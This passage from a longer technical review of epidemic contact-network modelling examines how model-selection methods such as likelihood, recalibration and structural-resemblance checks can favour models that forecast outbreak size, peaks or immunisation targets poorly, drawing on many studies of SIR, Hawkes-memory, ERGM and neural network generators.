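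Using a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the first 20% of a simulated SIR epidemic, with data on the susceptible, infected and recovered groups. The networks fitted that part almost exactly but could not reliably forecast the rest.

### How long the tie lasts

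Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional Order or False Memory*, measured how much of an epidemic a modeller must see before competing models differ in how well they fit the data. They studied SIR models in which the rate of change depends on the epidemic's whole history. A number called the order controls this dependence, and an order of 1 gives the ordinary SIR model. They simulated epidemics with order 0.9 in a population of a million, then fitted models with several orders to the early case counts.

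They scored each fit by its deviance, which is twice the gap between its log-likelihood and that of a perfect fit, so a lower deviance means a closer fit. These results are for fits to the first 60 days of one simulated epidemic. Its true peak was 29,070 new cases a day, on day 95.

| Order | Deviance | Predicted peak (cases a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67.6 | 38,147 |
| 0.9 (true) | 68.2 | 25,517 |
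| 1.0 | 68.6 | 21,806 |

The deviances differ by at most 1.0, less than the 3.84 required to reject a model in the usual statistical test, yet the predicted peaks differ by 75%. The model with the best likelihood gave the worst forecast, although with gaps this small the ranking is mostly chance. Even the model with the right order missed the peak by 12%, because its other parameters were uncertain too.

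Across many such epidemics, the test rejected wrong orders at most 5% of the time when the data ended two weeks or more before the peak, and at least 95% of the time once the data included the peak. Likelihood eventually identifies the right model, but by then the officer no longer needs a forecast of the peak. With noisier counts, closer to real case reports, even data that ran five days past the peak were rarely enough to reject the wrong orders.

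The officer can at least avoid false confidence by averaging the forecasts of all the orders, with more weight on those that fitted better. When Hossain and Alam forecast from the single best fit to the first 60 days, their 90% intervals contained the true peak in only 2% of simulations. Averaging raised this to 55%, and to 95% with 80 days of data. With noisier counts, the figure at 80 days was only 68%.

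The same problem appears in real data. Hossain and Alam fitted their models to American COVID-19 cases from 1 March to 9 April 2020, assuming an infectious period of 5, 7 or 10 days. The assumed period made almost no difference to the fit, because the estimated transmission rate changed to keep the growth rate near 0.12 a day. In an ordinary SIR model with that growth rate, a 5-day infectious period implies a reproduction number of 1.6 and a peak with 8% of the population infectious. A 10-day period implies a reproduction number of 2.2 and a peak with 19% infectious.

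### Data that can break the tie

An officer who can't wait for the peak needs other data. D'Amour and colleagues point to measurements of the virus in patients and studies of contact patterns, which help establish how long people are infectious and the transmission rate, respectively. If doctors find that patients in the hypothetical city stop being infectious after about two days, the officer can rule out the slow disease and its peak of 300,000.

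Contact tracing can help too, because it reveals the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* gives a formula for converting growth into a reproduction number when the intervals follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed shape. With growth rate r, mean interval m and shape a, it can be written as

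R₀ = (1 + r × m / a)^a

The SIR model corresponds to a = 1 and m = D, which gives a reproduction number of 3 for the slow disease and 1.2 for the fast one. If the slow disease's intervals cluster more tightly around 20 days, with a = 4, its reproduction number rises from 3 to 5.1. The same change in a raises the fast disease's number only from 1.2 to 1.22. The average interval is therefore not enough to estimate the reproduction number of a disease with long intervals.

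Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, warn that misinterpreting traced intervals leads to wrong reproduction numbers. In a growing outbreak, most infectious people caught the disease recently, so tracing back from new cases to their sources finds too many short intervals. An officer who used these intervals without correction would underestimate the reproduction number.

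Knowing the infectious period still leaves the number of contacts uncertain. If people have twice as many contacts but each is about half as likely to transmit the infection, the epidemic curve looks much the same. Guzmán, Malizia and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Inferring contact network characteristics from epidemic data via compact mean-field models*, when they fitted a network model to about 500 COVID-19 cases in Seoul. They had dates of symptoms and positive tests, and their estimates of the recovery rate hardly varied. But their estimate of the average number of contacts was 12.8, 9.0 or 4.6, depending on whether they summarised the plausible values by the mean, the median or the most probable combination. The reproduction number was 2.35 by the first method and about 1.4 by the other two.

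The Seoul records also included the number of contacts each patient had, 7.61 on average. When Guzmán and colleagues fixed the average at that value, all three methods gave a reproduction number between 1.42 and 1.47. Contact data can therefore help even if the officer only wants to interpret a case curve. Guzmán and colleagues caution that these counts depend on what people noticed and remembered.

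### Recalibrating a model with the wrong contacts

A modeller might reasonably object that errors in the contact network don't matter much in practice, because modellers can adjust the transmission rate to compensate. If the simulated outbreak grows too slowly, they can raise the rate until the outbreak grows as fast as the real one. Ahmad and Xu used the same infection probability for all four of their network models, so this adjustment might remove some of the errors they found.

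In *Recalibrating disease parameters for increasing realism in modeling epidemics in closed settings*, Bioglio, Génois and colleagues (2016) tested how well homogeneous mixing, the crudest contact model, can reproduce epidemics once its parameters are recalibrated. They used badge data from an office with 92 people, a high school with 326 and a conference with 403, and chose nine combinations of reproduction number and recovery rate typical of respiratory diseases. For each, they simulated 10,000 epidemics on the recorded contacts and averaged the share of people infectious at each point in time. They then searched for the reproduction number and recovery rate that made homogeneous mixing match this average curve most closely.

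The recalibrated models predicted the height of the peak well, with a median error between about 3% and 10% in every setting. They predicted its timing less accurately, with a median error below 10% for the conference and about 17% for the school. The office results varied depending on which departments were included.

The median errors for outbreak size were also below 20%, but Bioglio and colleagues compared the logarithms of the sizes, which makes errors look smaller. If size is a number of people, the relationship they report means that an outbreak that infects 10 people on the real contacts infects about 16 in the recalibrated model. That is 60% too many people, but an error of only about 20% on the logarithmic scale. The relative error is smaller for larger outbreaks, with 100 people becoming about 127.

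So recalibration can absorb much of the error from a very simple contact model. But the adjustment differs from place to place:

| Setting | Reproduction number multiplied by | Recovery rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Conference | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| High school | 0.89 | 1.72 |

A modeller who applied the office adjustment to a school would raise the reproduction number when it should go down slightly. This matters for simulations of whole countries, which often assume homogeneous mixing inside every school and workplace. Bioglio and colleagues had only one dataset for each kind of place, so it isn't clear that the school figures would apply to another school.

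They also had to change both parameters, because changing only one could not match both the early growth and the tail of the epidemic. In the school, the recalibrated model needed an infectious period of about 2.9 days for a disease whose true period was 5 days. The officer can use clinical data to distinguish the slow disease from the fast one only if she sets the infectious period to its true value, but this kind of recalibration works by setting it to a false one. The false value could also mislead her if she used the model to test a policy such as isolating patients after three days, since most of the simulated patients would already have recovered.

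The biggest limitation is that Bioglio and colleagues fitted the whole epidemic curve, including the peak. Their errors measure how well a simple model can describe a finished epidemic, whereas an officer in the third week of an epidemic can fit a model only to the growth so far.

### Outbreaks that grow alike and end differently

A model can match an epidemic's growth rate and infectious period and still be far off on the outbreak's size. Suppose a tenth of the people in a town meet 30 others a day and the rest meet 3. People meet at random, so the busy people also appear more often among everyone else's contacts. With a reproduction number of 2, the SIR equations adapted to these two groups predict that the outbreak infects about 84% of the busy people but only 17% of the others, or 23% of the town. If everyone had the same number of contacts, an outbreak with the same reproduction number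 would infect 80% of the town.

The two outbreaks grow at the same rate at first, so a modeller who assumed everyone had the same number of contacts could match the early cases perfectly and still overestimate the outbreak's size more than threefold. People with many contacts drive the early growth, but once most of them have recovered, the people still susceptible have few contacts and the outbreak fades.

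*A Machine Learning Framework for Constructing Heterogeneous Contact Networks* (Murray Kearney, Davis and Keeling, 2026) reports the same effect in networks based on British contact surveys. The researchers used one survey from before the pandemic and three snapshots from a later survey, two during lockdowns and one after reopening in 2022. For each of these four datasets, they built a network of 100,000 people that reproduced how many contacts people had, with which age groups and for how long. They chose the complexity of the model that generated each network using a penalised likelihood on respondents held out from fitting. For comparison, they built a block model that used age groups as communities and gave people of the same age similar numbers of contacts.

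Murray Kearney and colleagues then compared outbreak sizes at the same reproduction number. When every contact was equally infectious, variation in the number of contacts per person made outbreaks in the three later networks much smaller than in the block model. The reduction was smaller when longer contacts carried more risk, because people with many contacts tend to have short ones. Even then, outbreaks in the 2022 network reached only about half the population at high reproduction numbers. The standard formula for homogeneous mixing gives 89% at a reproduction number of 2.5. They found similar results when they matched the networks on early growth rate instead, as a modeller recalibrating to case counts would.

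The effect of age structure is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, age structure also reduces outbreak size substantially, but in the detailed results it made outbreaks smaller on the 2020 lockdown network and larger on the 2022 one. According to the discussion section, its role in outbreak size is limited.

With the pre-pandemic survey, by contrast, all the models produced fairly similar outbreaks. The survey limited how many contacts people could report, so the people with the most contacts were largely missing from the data. A modeller with only that survey could easily conclude that recalibration was enough.

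Nobody has a complete record of a country's contacts, so Murray Kearney and colleagues couldn't check which outbreak sizes were right. They did compare k, a measure of how unevenly people pass on the infection, which is lower when a few people cause most of the cases. Estimates of k for COVID-19 are generally between 0.1 and 0.7. In the networks with varied contact numbers and durations, k fell in this range for three of the four surveys, while in the block model it was above 1 for all four. This is some evidence that the more detailed networks, and their smaller outbreaks, are closer to reality.

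Recalibration is most useful for errors that make an outbreak grow uniformly too fast or too slowly, and it may be all an officer needs for a forecast of the next week or two. It can't correct for who has already been infected, which matters more as the epidemic nears its peak. It must also be repeated whenever an intervention changes people's contacts. At the same reproduction number, the lockdown networks had larger outbreaks than the 2022 network, because lockdown had mainly removed the very high contact numbers. A modeller who represented lockdown only by lowering the transmission rate would miss this change.

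Some models can't answer certain policy questions, however well they fit the curve. In the 2022 network, children aged 5 to 11 accounted for over 40% of the early growth, which suggests closing primary schools could have a large effect. A homogeneous-mixing model recalibrated to the same cases doesn't distinguish children from adults, so an officer can't use it to compare closing primary schools with closing offices.

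## Models of when people meet and whom they meet again

Most of the contact models so far ignore when people meet, although the order of contacts affects whom an infection can reach. Models that include timing have to explain why contacts cluster in time. One explanation is node memory, which means that a person who has just had a contact is more likely to have another soon, with anyone. Another is tie memory, which means that a person is more likely to choose a recent partner again. Some generators of artificial contact data use memory of past contacts and also let each person's activity rise and fall. One example is the model in *Emerging Activity Temporal Hypergraph (EATH), a model for generating realistic time-varying hypergraphs* (Mancastroppa, Cencetti and Barrat, 2025).

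The preprint *Fundamental limits to identifying node and tie memory in temporal networks* (Tizzani, 2026) tested whether contact data can reveal which kind of memory drives contacts, and how much choosing the wrong kind would distort a simulated epidemic. On contact data from a high school, a model with both node and tie memory underestimated outbreak size by up to a factor of two. Removing node memory can't improve the model's fit to the contact data, but it made the simulations more accurate when the disease spread slowly.

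### Two formulas for a contact

In Tizzani's model every contact has an initiator. One formula gives the rate at which person i initiates contacts at time t:

ρ_i(t) = a_i + n × Σ γ e^(−γ(t − t_k))

Here a_i is person i's baseline rate, and the sum runs over the contacts i has already initiated, at times t_k. Each contact raises the rate, and the increase fades at speed γ. This is a Hawkes process, like the models of calls and emails described earlier.

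The node memory n is the average number of further contacts that one contact triggers directly. If n is 0.5, a spontaneous contact triggers 0.5 contacts on average, those trigger 0.25, and so on. The average total, including the spontaneous contact, is 1/(1 − n), which is 2 when n is 0.5 and 10 when n is 0.9.

The other formula gives the probability that i's partner is person j:

π(j | i, t) = [b_j + κ × m_ij(t)] / Σ [b_l + κ × m_il(t)]

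The sum in the denominator runs over everyone i could have chosen. The number b_j is j's general popularity, which averages 1 across the group. Each past contact between i and j adds 1 to m_ij, and this contribution also fades with time. The strength of tie memory is κ.

Suppose Ana belongs to a group of 40 equally popular people and has just met Ben, her first contact of the day. If κ is 20, Ben has weight 21 and the other 38 people have weight 1 each. The chance that she chooses Ben again is 21/59, or 36%. Without tie memory it would be 1/39, or under 3%.

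### Why badges blur the two

If the record includes who initiated each contact, the log-likelihood is the sum of two separate parts, one for when people act, which contains n, and one for whom they choose, which contains κ. A researcher can therefore estimate n and κ independently. Tizzani simulated 1,553 contacts among 40 people with n = 0.50 and κ = 20, and fitting the model to those contacts gave estimates of 0.491 and 19.45.

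Badges record that two people faced each other, but not who started the contact. Suppose Ana starts a conversation with Ben at 9:00 and they talk again at 9:05. If Ana also started the second conversation, it is evidence for both kinds of memory, because she acted again soon and chose the same person. If Ben started it, and he had not initiated any contact recently, it is evidence only for tie memory. The likelihood has to average over both possibilities for every contact, and 1,553 contacts have 2^1,553 combinations. Tizzani therefore drew plausible sets of initiators at random and fitted the model to each.

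Without the initiators, the estimate of n for the simulated contacts fell to 0.343 and the estimate of κ rose to 24.29. The two estimates were negatively correlated, at −0.60, because a set of initiators that implied more node memory implied less tie memory. Some of the error came from the approximate method of drawing initiators, but a more exact method gave nearly the same correlation, −0.62. Revealing the true initiators of some contacts moved both estimates back towards the correct values, so recording who approached whom for even part of a study's sample would help in estimating them.

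### The same amount of contact, different outbreaks

Tizzani simulated pairs of networks matched on activity, one with only node memory and one with only tie memory, to see whether the difference matters for epidemics. In one test with 100 people, SIR outbreaks reached 55% of the population on the node-memory network and 65% on the tie-memory network.

In another test, with 200 people, outbreaks were larger on the node-memory network by 0.069 of the population. Tizzani then shuffled the timestamps to see how much of this gap came from timing. *Modern temporal network theory* (2015) describes the standard procedure, which swaps the time of each contact with that of another chosen at random. The shuffled record keeps the same pairs, the number of contacts per pair and the number of contacts in each hour, but loses the order of contacts and most of the bursts. After shuffling, the gap fell from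 0.069 to 0.004, so about 94% of it came from timing. None of the static models that Ahmad and Xu compared could have reproduced this timing effect.

The direction of the difference changed between the two tests because bursts have opposite effects on an epidemic. Bursts can sustain a disease that would otherwise die out, because people catch infections through contacts, so someone newly infected is often in the middle of a burst and about to make many more. Suppose infectious people make ten contacts on average before recovering, and each contact has a 6% chance of passing on the infection. With steady timing, everyone makes ten contacts and infects 0.6 others on average, so the outbreak fades. With bursts, half of people make no contacts and half make twenty. Those who make twenty infect 1.2 others on average, so the outbreak can grow.

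If each contact has a 30% chance of passing on the infection, the outbreak can grow easily either way, and the quiet spells matter more. A randomly chosen first case has a 50% chance of meeting nobody, which ends the outbreak at once. With ten steady contacts, the chance of infecting nobody is 3%.

In Tizzani's larger simulations, with up to 10,000 people, bursts helped a weak infection persist. A disease that people can catch repeatedly persisted once the chance of transmission per contact reached about 0.14 with node memory, compared with about 0.30 with tie memory or no memory. The result can also reverse when some people are much more active than others, as in a real school, because node memory can turn the busiest people into superspreaders during their bursts.

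Earlier studies also found effects in both directions, partly because they measured different outcomes:

- In *Time varying networks and the weakness of strong ties* (2013), repeated contact with the same partners roughly doubled the time a simulated infection took to reach everyone.
- *Evolving nature of human contact networks with its impact on epidemic processes* (2019) reports that memory of past contacts slowed spreading on real networks, while people's switching between active and inactive states sped it up.
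- Tizzani, Lenti and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemic Spreading and Aging in Temporal Networks with Memory*, found that memory makes it easier for an epidemic to take off in the long run. Before that, the threshold for an epidemic depends strongly on when it starts.

*Probing empirical contact networks by simulation of spreading dynamics* (2017) simulated SIR outbreaks on 29 recorded contact networks, first with the real timestamps and then with randomised ones. The effect varied, but in most of the networks outbreaks were smaller with the real timing. Real timing can have the opposite effect when a person becomes infected only after several exposures close together. In *Bursty communication patterns facilitate spreading in a threshold-based epidemic dynamics* (2012), which models this kind of infection, real bursts produced larger outbreaks than shuffled timing over a broad range of settings,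 because a burst can deliver enough exposures before their effect wears off.

A modeller therefore can't choose a kind of memory for convenience and apply a standard correction afterwards. The obvious alternative is to use the likelihood to choose.

### What the fit to a high school measured

Tizzani fitted the model to the badge data that Mastrandrea and colleagues collected from 327 students in Marseille. The badges log a reading every 20 seconds, so a ten-minute conversation appears as about 30 readings. A model fitted directly to these readings would reflect the 20-second recording interval rather than when students met, so Tizzani merged readings of the same pair that were at most a minute apart. This left 12,472 contacts on the first day.

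The fitted node memory for that day was 0.863, with a boost that faded over about seven minutes. Taken literally, this estimate means that each spontaneous contact led to about seven contacts in total, including itself. The fitted tie memory was 56, with a boost that faded over nearly eight hours.

But a high value of n doesn't necessarily mean that one contact makes another more likely. Suppose each gap between Ana's contacts has a 90% chance of being one minute and a 10% chance of being an hour, whatever the previous gap was. Her contacts come in runs of ten on average. A Hawkes model with n near 0.9 produces clusters that also average ten contacts, so it would fit her day quite well even though the gaps are independent of one another.

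One can test this by shuffling the order of each person's gaps and refitting the model. Unlike the timestamp shuffle, this keeps every gap at its original length. If short gaps tend to follow short gaps, shuffling destroys that pattern and n should fall. On real records, shuffling typically changed n by less than 10%. Tizzani also measured the memory in the order of the gaps without the Hawkes model and found less than a tenth of what the fitted n implied. Most of the fitted n therefore reflects the distribution of waiting times.

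The estimator can detect node memory that takes the form the model assumes. Tizzani simulated contacts with the students' real activity levels and a true n of 0.80, and the fit returned 0.806. Shuffling the gaps into random order made this estimate fall sharply towards zero.

Shuffling is less reliable when the memory has a different form. In simulated contacts whose memory faded slowly over many timescales, the shuffling test could not distinguish real memory from none, even with a more flexible model. The result for the school is stronger because the direct measurements also showed little memory.

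### A better fit and smaller outbreaks

Tizzani compared outbreaks simulated from the fitted models with outbreaks on the recorded contacts in a 55-person part of the high-school network. The full model underestimated outbreak size by up to a factor of two. With tie memory but no node memory, simulated outbreaks were 0.67 to 1.02 times the size of those on the recorded contacts when the chance of transmission was low, and 1.5 to 1.7 times when it was high.

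The model without node memory is the full model with n set to zero, so the full model's best in-sample likelihood can't be lower. In this school it was almost certainly much higher, because n was estimated at 0.863 with a standard error of only 0.009. An officer who chose between the models by likelihood would therefore pick the full model, which gives the worse simulation of a slowly spreading disease.

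Tizzani reports no held-out likelihood, so this isn't direct evidence about held-out scores. But overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because node memory adds only two parameters, its strength and how quickly it fades, and the estimated strength was 0.86 or 0.87 on each of the four full days. The fifth day was a half day and gave 0.58, but tests on simulated data show that the estimate comes out too low when each person has few contacts. Node memory would probably also raise the likelihood that a model fitted on Monday gives to Tuesday's contacts, since Tuesday's waiting times are just as uneven.

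Neither model gets the timing of contacts right. The full model reproduces uneven waiting times by making contacts trigger one another, and Tizzani blames this triggering for the model's small outbreaks. The restricted model, which removes node memory, spreads each person's contacts randomly over the day at a constant average rate. Long quiet spells then occur only by chance, which may be why its outbreaks are too large, rather than too small, when the disease spreads easily.

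The result was different for a record of 13 baboons, where the full model's outbreaks were within 6% of those on the recorded contacts at most transmission probabilities. Two datasets, one from part of a school and one from a small group of animals, are too few to show how often the better-fitting model simulates outbreaks less accurately.

### Higher likelihoods that don't fix the problem

A natural response is to improve the model of timing, which Tizzani did by replacing the single fading boost with a mixture of fast and slow ones. On the high-school data, this raised the log-likelihood by about 1,200, a large improvement for a few extra parameters. The fitted node memory rose only from 0.91 to 0.95, but that nearly doubles the average cluster, from 11 contacts to 20. The better-fitting model therefore implies more triggering, although the direct measurements found very little. For a hospital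 ward, the log-likelihood rose by 175 and the node memory fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

The likelihood can even rise without limit while the model gets worse. Because badges record time in steps of 20 seconds, a student in a group conversation may appear to start two contacts at the same moment. The model can explain the second contact by making the boost from the first extremely strong and brief, and the likelihood keeps rising as the boost gets shorter. Tizzani prevents this by requiring the boost to last at least one time step. Without this limit, a researcher could not tell from the likelihood that the fit had become meaningless.

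Checking whether the model fits at all is more useful here than comparing likelihoods. Each gap between contacts can be converted from minutes into the number of contacts the model predicted during it. If the model is correct, the converted gaps should be independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. The high school's gaps failed this test, which gave a reason to distrust the fitted node memory before anyone simulated an epidemic. Passing would not have guaranteed good simulations, since the tests missed one wrong form of memory that Tizzani deliberately put into simulated data.

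### A case where likelihood chose well

*Change points, memory and epidemic spreading in temporal networks* (Peixoto and Gauvin, 2018) used a different kind of likelihood to choose among models of badge data, and the chosen model simulated well. The paper treated the record as a sequence of contacts in which the probability of each contact can depend on the last few. A model's order is the number of earlier contacts that affect this probability. With order 0, the probability that Ana and Ben are the next pair to meet depends only on how often they meet, and with order 1 it also depends on which pair met last.

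The ordinary in-sample likelihood always rises with the model's order, so using it to choose the order would give the most complicated model. Peixoto and Gauvin instead averaged the likelihood over all possible values of the model's probabilities. This integrated likelihood penalises complexity, because a model with many parameters has many settings that fit badly and lower the average.

The first models assumed that the probabilities stayed the same throughout the record. For a high school with 126 students, the integrated likelihood was highest for order 0. But at every order, including 0, the model's simulated epidemics were very different from those on the recorded contacts, because the latter sped up and slowed down abruptly.

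They then let the probabilities change over time and estimated the change points from the data. The integrated likelihood was higher than before at every order, and was now highest at order 1. Epidemics simulated from this model closely followed those on the real contacts, including the sudden changes in speed. The estimated change points matched shifts between periods when students stayed in their classes and periods when they mixed. The results were similar for the Lyon primary school and a hospital ward with 75 people.

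Models of order 2 and 3 matched the real epidemics slightly better still, although their integrated likelihood was lower. Peixoto and Gauvin attribute this to overfitting. That is plausible because, like Ahmad and Xu, they simulated epidemics on the same contacts they had used for fitting. A model of high enough order would reproduce those contacts exactly, with a perfect in-sample likelihood and nearly perfect simulations.

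The change points may also help explain Tizzani's result. That model keeps each student's baseline rate constant through the day, so it can only account for the burst of conversation when the bell rings through node memory. A version that includes the school timetable might fit better and need less node memory. It would also keep the quiet spells during lessons, which the restricted model leaves out.

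## Structural resemblance as the test of a synthetic network

Researchers can't compare every network model by likelihood. Some neural networks generate contacts through so many random steps that nobody can calculate the probability of a particular contact network, and some simpler models have a likelihood that carries almost no information. The usual alternative is to generate networks from the model and check whether they look like the real one. This check is a good way to judge epidemic simulations only if the features compared are the ones that affect how the disease spreads.

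### Features that researchers compare

Besides degree, three common features are clustering, modularity and the largest eigenvalue.

A person's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of their contacts who have met each other. In the five-person outbreak described earlier, Ben met Ana, Chloe and Dev. Of the three pairs among them, only Chloe and Dev had met, so Ben's coefficient is 1/3. Clustering can slow an epidemic because a person's contacts infect one another and then have fewer susceptible people left to infect.

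Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into communities. It is the share of edges inside communities, minus the share expected there if people kept their number of contacts but met at random. In the earlier example of a school with two year groups, 3,000 of the 3,500 edges are within a year, or 86%. Half would be if contacts were random, so the modularity is 0.36. High modularity can keep an infection within one community. *Social structure contains epidemics and regulates individual roles in disease transmission* reports this effect in simulations on badger networks. Networks with the same degrees but no spatial structure had lower modularity and larger outbreaks. The effect may be small in many populations, since *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* cites evidence that it becomes pronounced only at very high modularity.

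The largest eigenvalue measures how fast something can multiply as it passes along the network's edges. If everyone starts with the number 1 and in each round replaces their number with the sum of their contacts' numbers, the average growth factor per round in the long run is the largest eigenvalue. For 101 people in a ring who each meet two neighbours, the eigenvalue is 2. If one person instead meets the other 100, who never meet each other, it is 10, although the average number of contacts is still about two.

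According to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), any undirected network affects the epidemic threshold only through its largest eigenvalue, for a wide range of diseases. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) states the simplest form of the rule, which is that an infection dies out if the ratio of its infection rate to its recovery rate is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The threshold is therefore 0.5 for the ring and 0.1 for the network with a hub. An officer can't use the threshold to predict how large an outbreak will be once it takes off.

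### What a structural check can miss

In a standard structural check, a researcher simulates perhaps 100 networks from the fitted model and compares them with the real one on three features: how many contacts each person has, how many contacts connected people have in common, and the shortest path length between people. *A General Marked Point Process Framework For Self-Exciting Network Evolution* (2025) reports a typical result, in which the model reproduced all three fairly well but generated too few people with only one to three contacts.

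*Spectral goodness of fit for network models* (2014) points out that a check of structural resemblance can't rank models that all pass or all fail. In its example, the check rejected both models even though one fitted much better than the other.

A model can also match every listed feature and still get others wrong. *Higher-order structure and epidemic dynamics in clustered networks* (2013) describes networks with the same degrees and clustering whose triangles overlap in different ways. *Generation and analysis of networks with a prescribed degree sequence* (2015) tests how much such differences matter. In one family of networks, degree and clustering were nearly enough to determine the course of an SIR epidemic. But a complex contagion, which spreads to people only after repeated exposure, produced outbreaks of different speed and size in two sets of networks with identical degrees and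 clustering.

### Configuration models and exponential random graphs

The configuration model copies everyone's degree and randomises everything else. Each person gets one loose end, or stub, per contact, and the modeller joins stubs at random. In a large network of this kind, the number of people each case infects early in an outbreak is

R₀ = T × [mean of d² − mean of d] / mean of d

where d is degree and T is the chance that an infectious person infects a given contact. If half of people have 2 contacts and half have 10, the fraction is (52 − 6)/6, or 7.7. If everyone has 6, it is 5. Copying the degrees therefore captures a lot of what drives early spread.

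Likelihood is almost useless for judging this model because the model gives zero probability to any network in which even one person's degree has changed. A model fitted to one day's contacts would almost certainly give zero probability to the next day's.

Randomly joined stubs rarely form triangles. An extension called the edge-triangle model also gives people triangle corners, which the modeller joins in threes. Other extensions add squares, larger groups and other small patterns. But two of these patterns can't share an edge, so the model misses many of the triangles in a tightly knit group.

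An exponential random graph model (ERGM) starts from a list of features:

P(network) = exp(θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …) / κ

Each z counts a feature, such as edges or triangles, and each θ controls how common that feature is. Suppose θ is −3 for edges and 1 for triangles. The odds that two people with no contacts in common have met are then e⁻³, a probability of about 5%. If they share two contacts, an edge between them would complete two triangles, which raises the odds to e⁻¹ and the probability to 27%. Pairs are therefore dependent, whereas they were independent in all four of Ahmad and Xu's models.

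The constant κ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it is a sum over every possible network. For 538 people, there are 2^144,453 possible networks. Nobody can compute this sum directly, so researchers fit ERGMs by simulation and then rely on structural checks to judge the fit.

### Which model matched the epidemics

Rolls, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *A Simulation Study Comparing Epidemic Dynamics*, compared ERGMs with configuration models and their extensions on three kinds of network: proximity in an American high school, romantic and sexual relationships among students, and drug injection in Melbourne. They generated 100 networks from each model and simulated 1,000 SIR epidemics on each, at a range of transmission probabilities.

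They made three networks from the high-school data by changing how long two people had to be together to count as a contact. For each, they tested whether the simulated networks had the right distribution of degrees:

| Minimum time together | People | Average degree | ERGM networks rejected | Edge-triangle networks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 538 | 2.5 | 38% | none |
| 60 minutes | 688 | 5.4 | 52% | none |
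| 6 minutes | 789 | 57.5 | no adequate ERGM | all |

The configuration models were better at reproducing degrees in the two sparser networks, and the ERGMs were better at reproducing clustering. With the 75-minute cutoff, the real network had 80 triangles. The ERGM's networks averaged 79, while the edge-triangle model produced too few.

ERGMs matched outbreak size slightly better. With the 60-minute cutoff, the configuration models, the ERGM and the real network all gave similar outbreak sizes. Even the Erdős-Rényi model, which reproduces neither degrees nor clustering, was off by at most about 8%.

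Failing the structural test didn't always matter either. With the 6-minute cutoff, the edge-triangle networks failed the degree test, probably because Rolls and colleagues had to delete more than 1,100 duplicate edges out of about 22,700. Outbreak sizes on these networks still closely followed those on the real network.

With the 75-minute cutoff, the ERGM passed the usual check on all 19 statistics in the paper's goodness-of-fit table, but it did not reproduce two chains of people, 8 and 14 links long, attached to the real network's well-connected core. None of the other models reproduced them either, so all the simulated epidemics ended too soon when transmission was very likely. The 19 statistics covered degrees, triangles and other small patterns, but none measured path length.

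A large structural error can be harmless, as it was in the relationships network. Only two of the network's 477 relationships were between people of the same sex, while models that ignored gender produced about 235. Yet one of them, the edge-triangle model, gave the same epidemics as a configuration model in which nearly all relationships were between men and women. Gender made no difference because the simulated disease passed equally easily between any two partners. For a disease that passes more easily from men to women than from women to men, the same error could matter a great deal.

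Rolls and colleagues couldn't determine which model is best from the drug-injection data, because the data came from a snowball sample, in which participants name others for the researchers to recruit. They didn't have the complete network, so they couldn't simulate epidemics on it to compare with those on the models' networks.

ERGMs also take much longer to fit. For the relationships network, Rolls and colleagues tried 31 versions over a week. The most complicated configuration model needs the network split into pieces, which took less than eight minutes even for the densest high-school network. If an officer only wants to estimate outbreak size, the extra accuracy may not be worth a week's work.

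### Using the epidemic itself as the check

A more direct approach is to compare simulated epidemics instead of the listed features. Potter, Smieszek and Sailer (2015) did this in *Modeling workplace contact networks*, the published version of the office study described earlier, to find out whether their model had captured the structure that matters for disease.

Their record of the real network was incomplete. They estimated that staff reported only about 56% of contacts under five minutes, but at least 93% of longer ones. Correcting for this adds contacts to the model and makes outbreaks larger, so even a perfect model would disagree with epidemics simulated on the reported contacts. They therefore also simulated epidemics from a version of the model without the correction. These outbreaks were close to those on the reported contacts but still didn't match, so they concluded that the model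 had missed some structure relevant to the disease.

A structural check had already suggested that the model would fit better with an extra term for clustering. Potter and colleagues left this term out, partly because an earlier high-school study had found that such terms didn't improve disease predictions. They thought it more likely that the model lacked some social groups or individual traits.

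Matching outbreak size was also an incomplete test. The same model predicted only roughly which staff would infect the most people, and an officer who checked only outbreak sizes would have had little warning of this.

In *TempoBiGen*, Vu, Segre and Adhikari (2025) used both kinds of check on a neural network that generates records of hospital staff visiting patients' rooms. They trained it on two weeks of data, with 118,209 visits by 1,939 staff. The network produces many overlapping sequences of visits, which they merged into one record by either of two methods. The snapshot method merges repeat visits in the same two-minute slot, and the adaptive method merges visits that start within two minutes of each other. They then gave each visit a duration, drawn either from a distribution fitted to the real durations or uniformly at random from the time available.

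They compared the daily networks of staff and rooms, then simulated SIR epidemics among staff who had used the same room:

| Version | Error in average degree | Error in clustering measure | Accuracy on outbreak size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged by whole day | 0.37 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Snapshot, fitted durations | 0.47 | 0.016 | second best |
| Adaptive, fitted durations | 0.67 | 0.019 | best |
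| Snapshot, uniform durations | 0.46 | 0.016 | worse |
| Adaptive, uniform durations | 0.69 | 0.019 | worse |

An officer who chose by structural scores would have picked the wrong version. The record merged by whole day was closest to the real data on average degree, but the researchers couldn't use it for this simulation because it had no start times within the day. Of the rest, the snapshot versions had better structural scores, but the adaptive version with fitted durations gave the most accurate outbreak sizes.

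Part of the reason is that the structural measures ignored duration. The simulation gave more weight to long visits and to staff who were in a room at the same time, so unrealistic durations made it less accurate without making the structural scores noticeably worse. The likelihood used in training wouldn't have helped either, because it applies to the sequences of visits before they are merged or given durations.

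### Choosing whom to immunise

An officer with a limited supply of vaccine needs to know which people to immunise. Mao, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models*, tested whether synthetic networks can help with this choice. They compared the configuration model with four neural generators:

- GraphRNN adds one person at a time and decides whom to connect them to.
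- EDGE starts with no edges and adds them in rounds, guided by degrees copied from real networks.
- SparseDiff starts with a random network and repeatedly adds and removes edges.
- GGSD generates eigenvalues and related quantities, then reconstructs a network from them.

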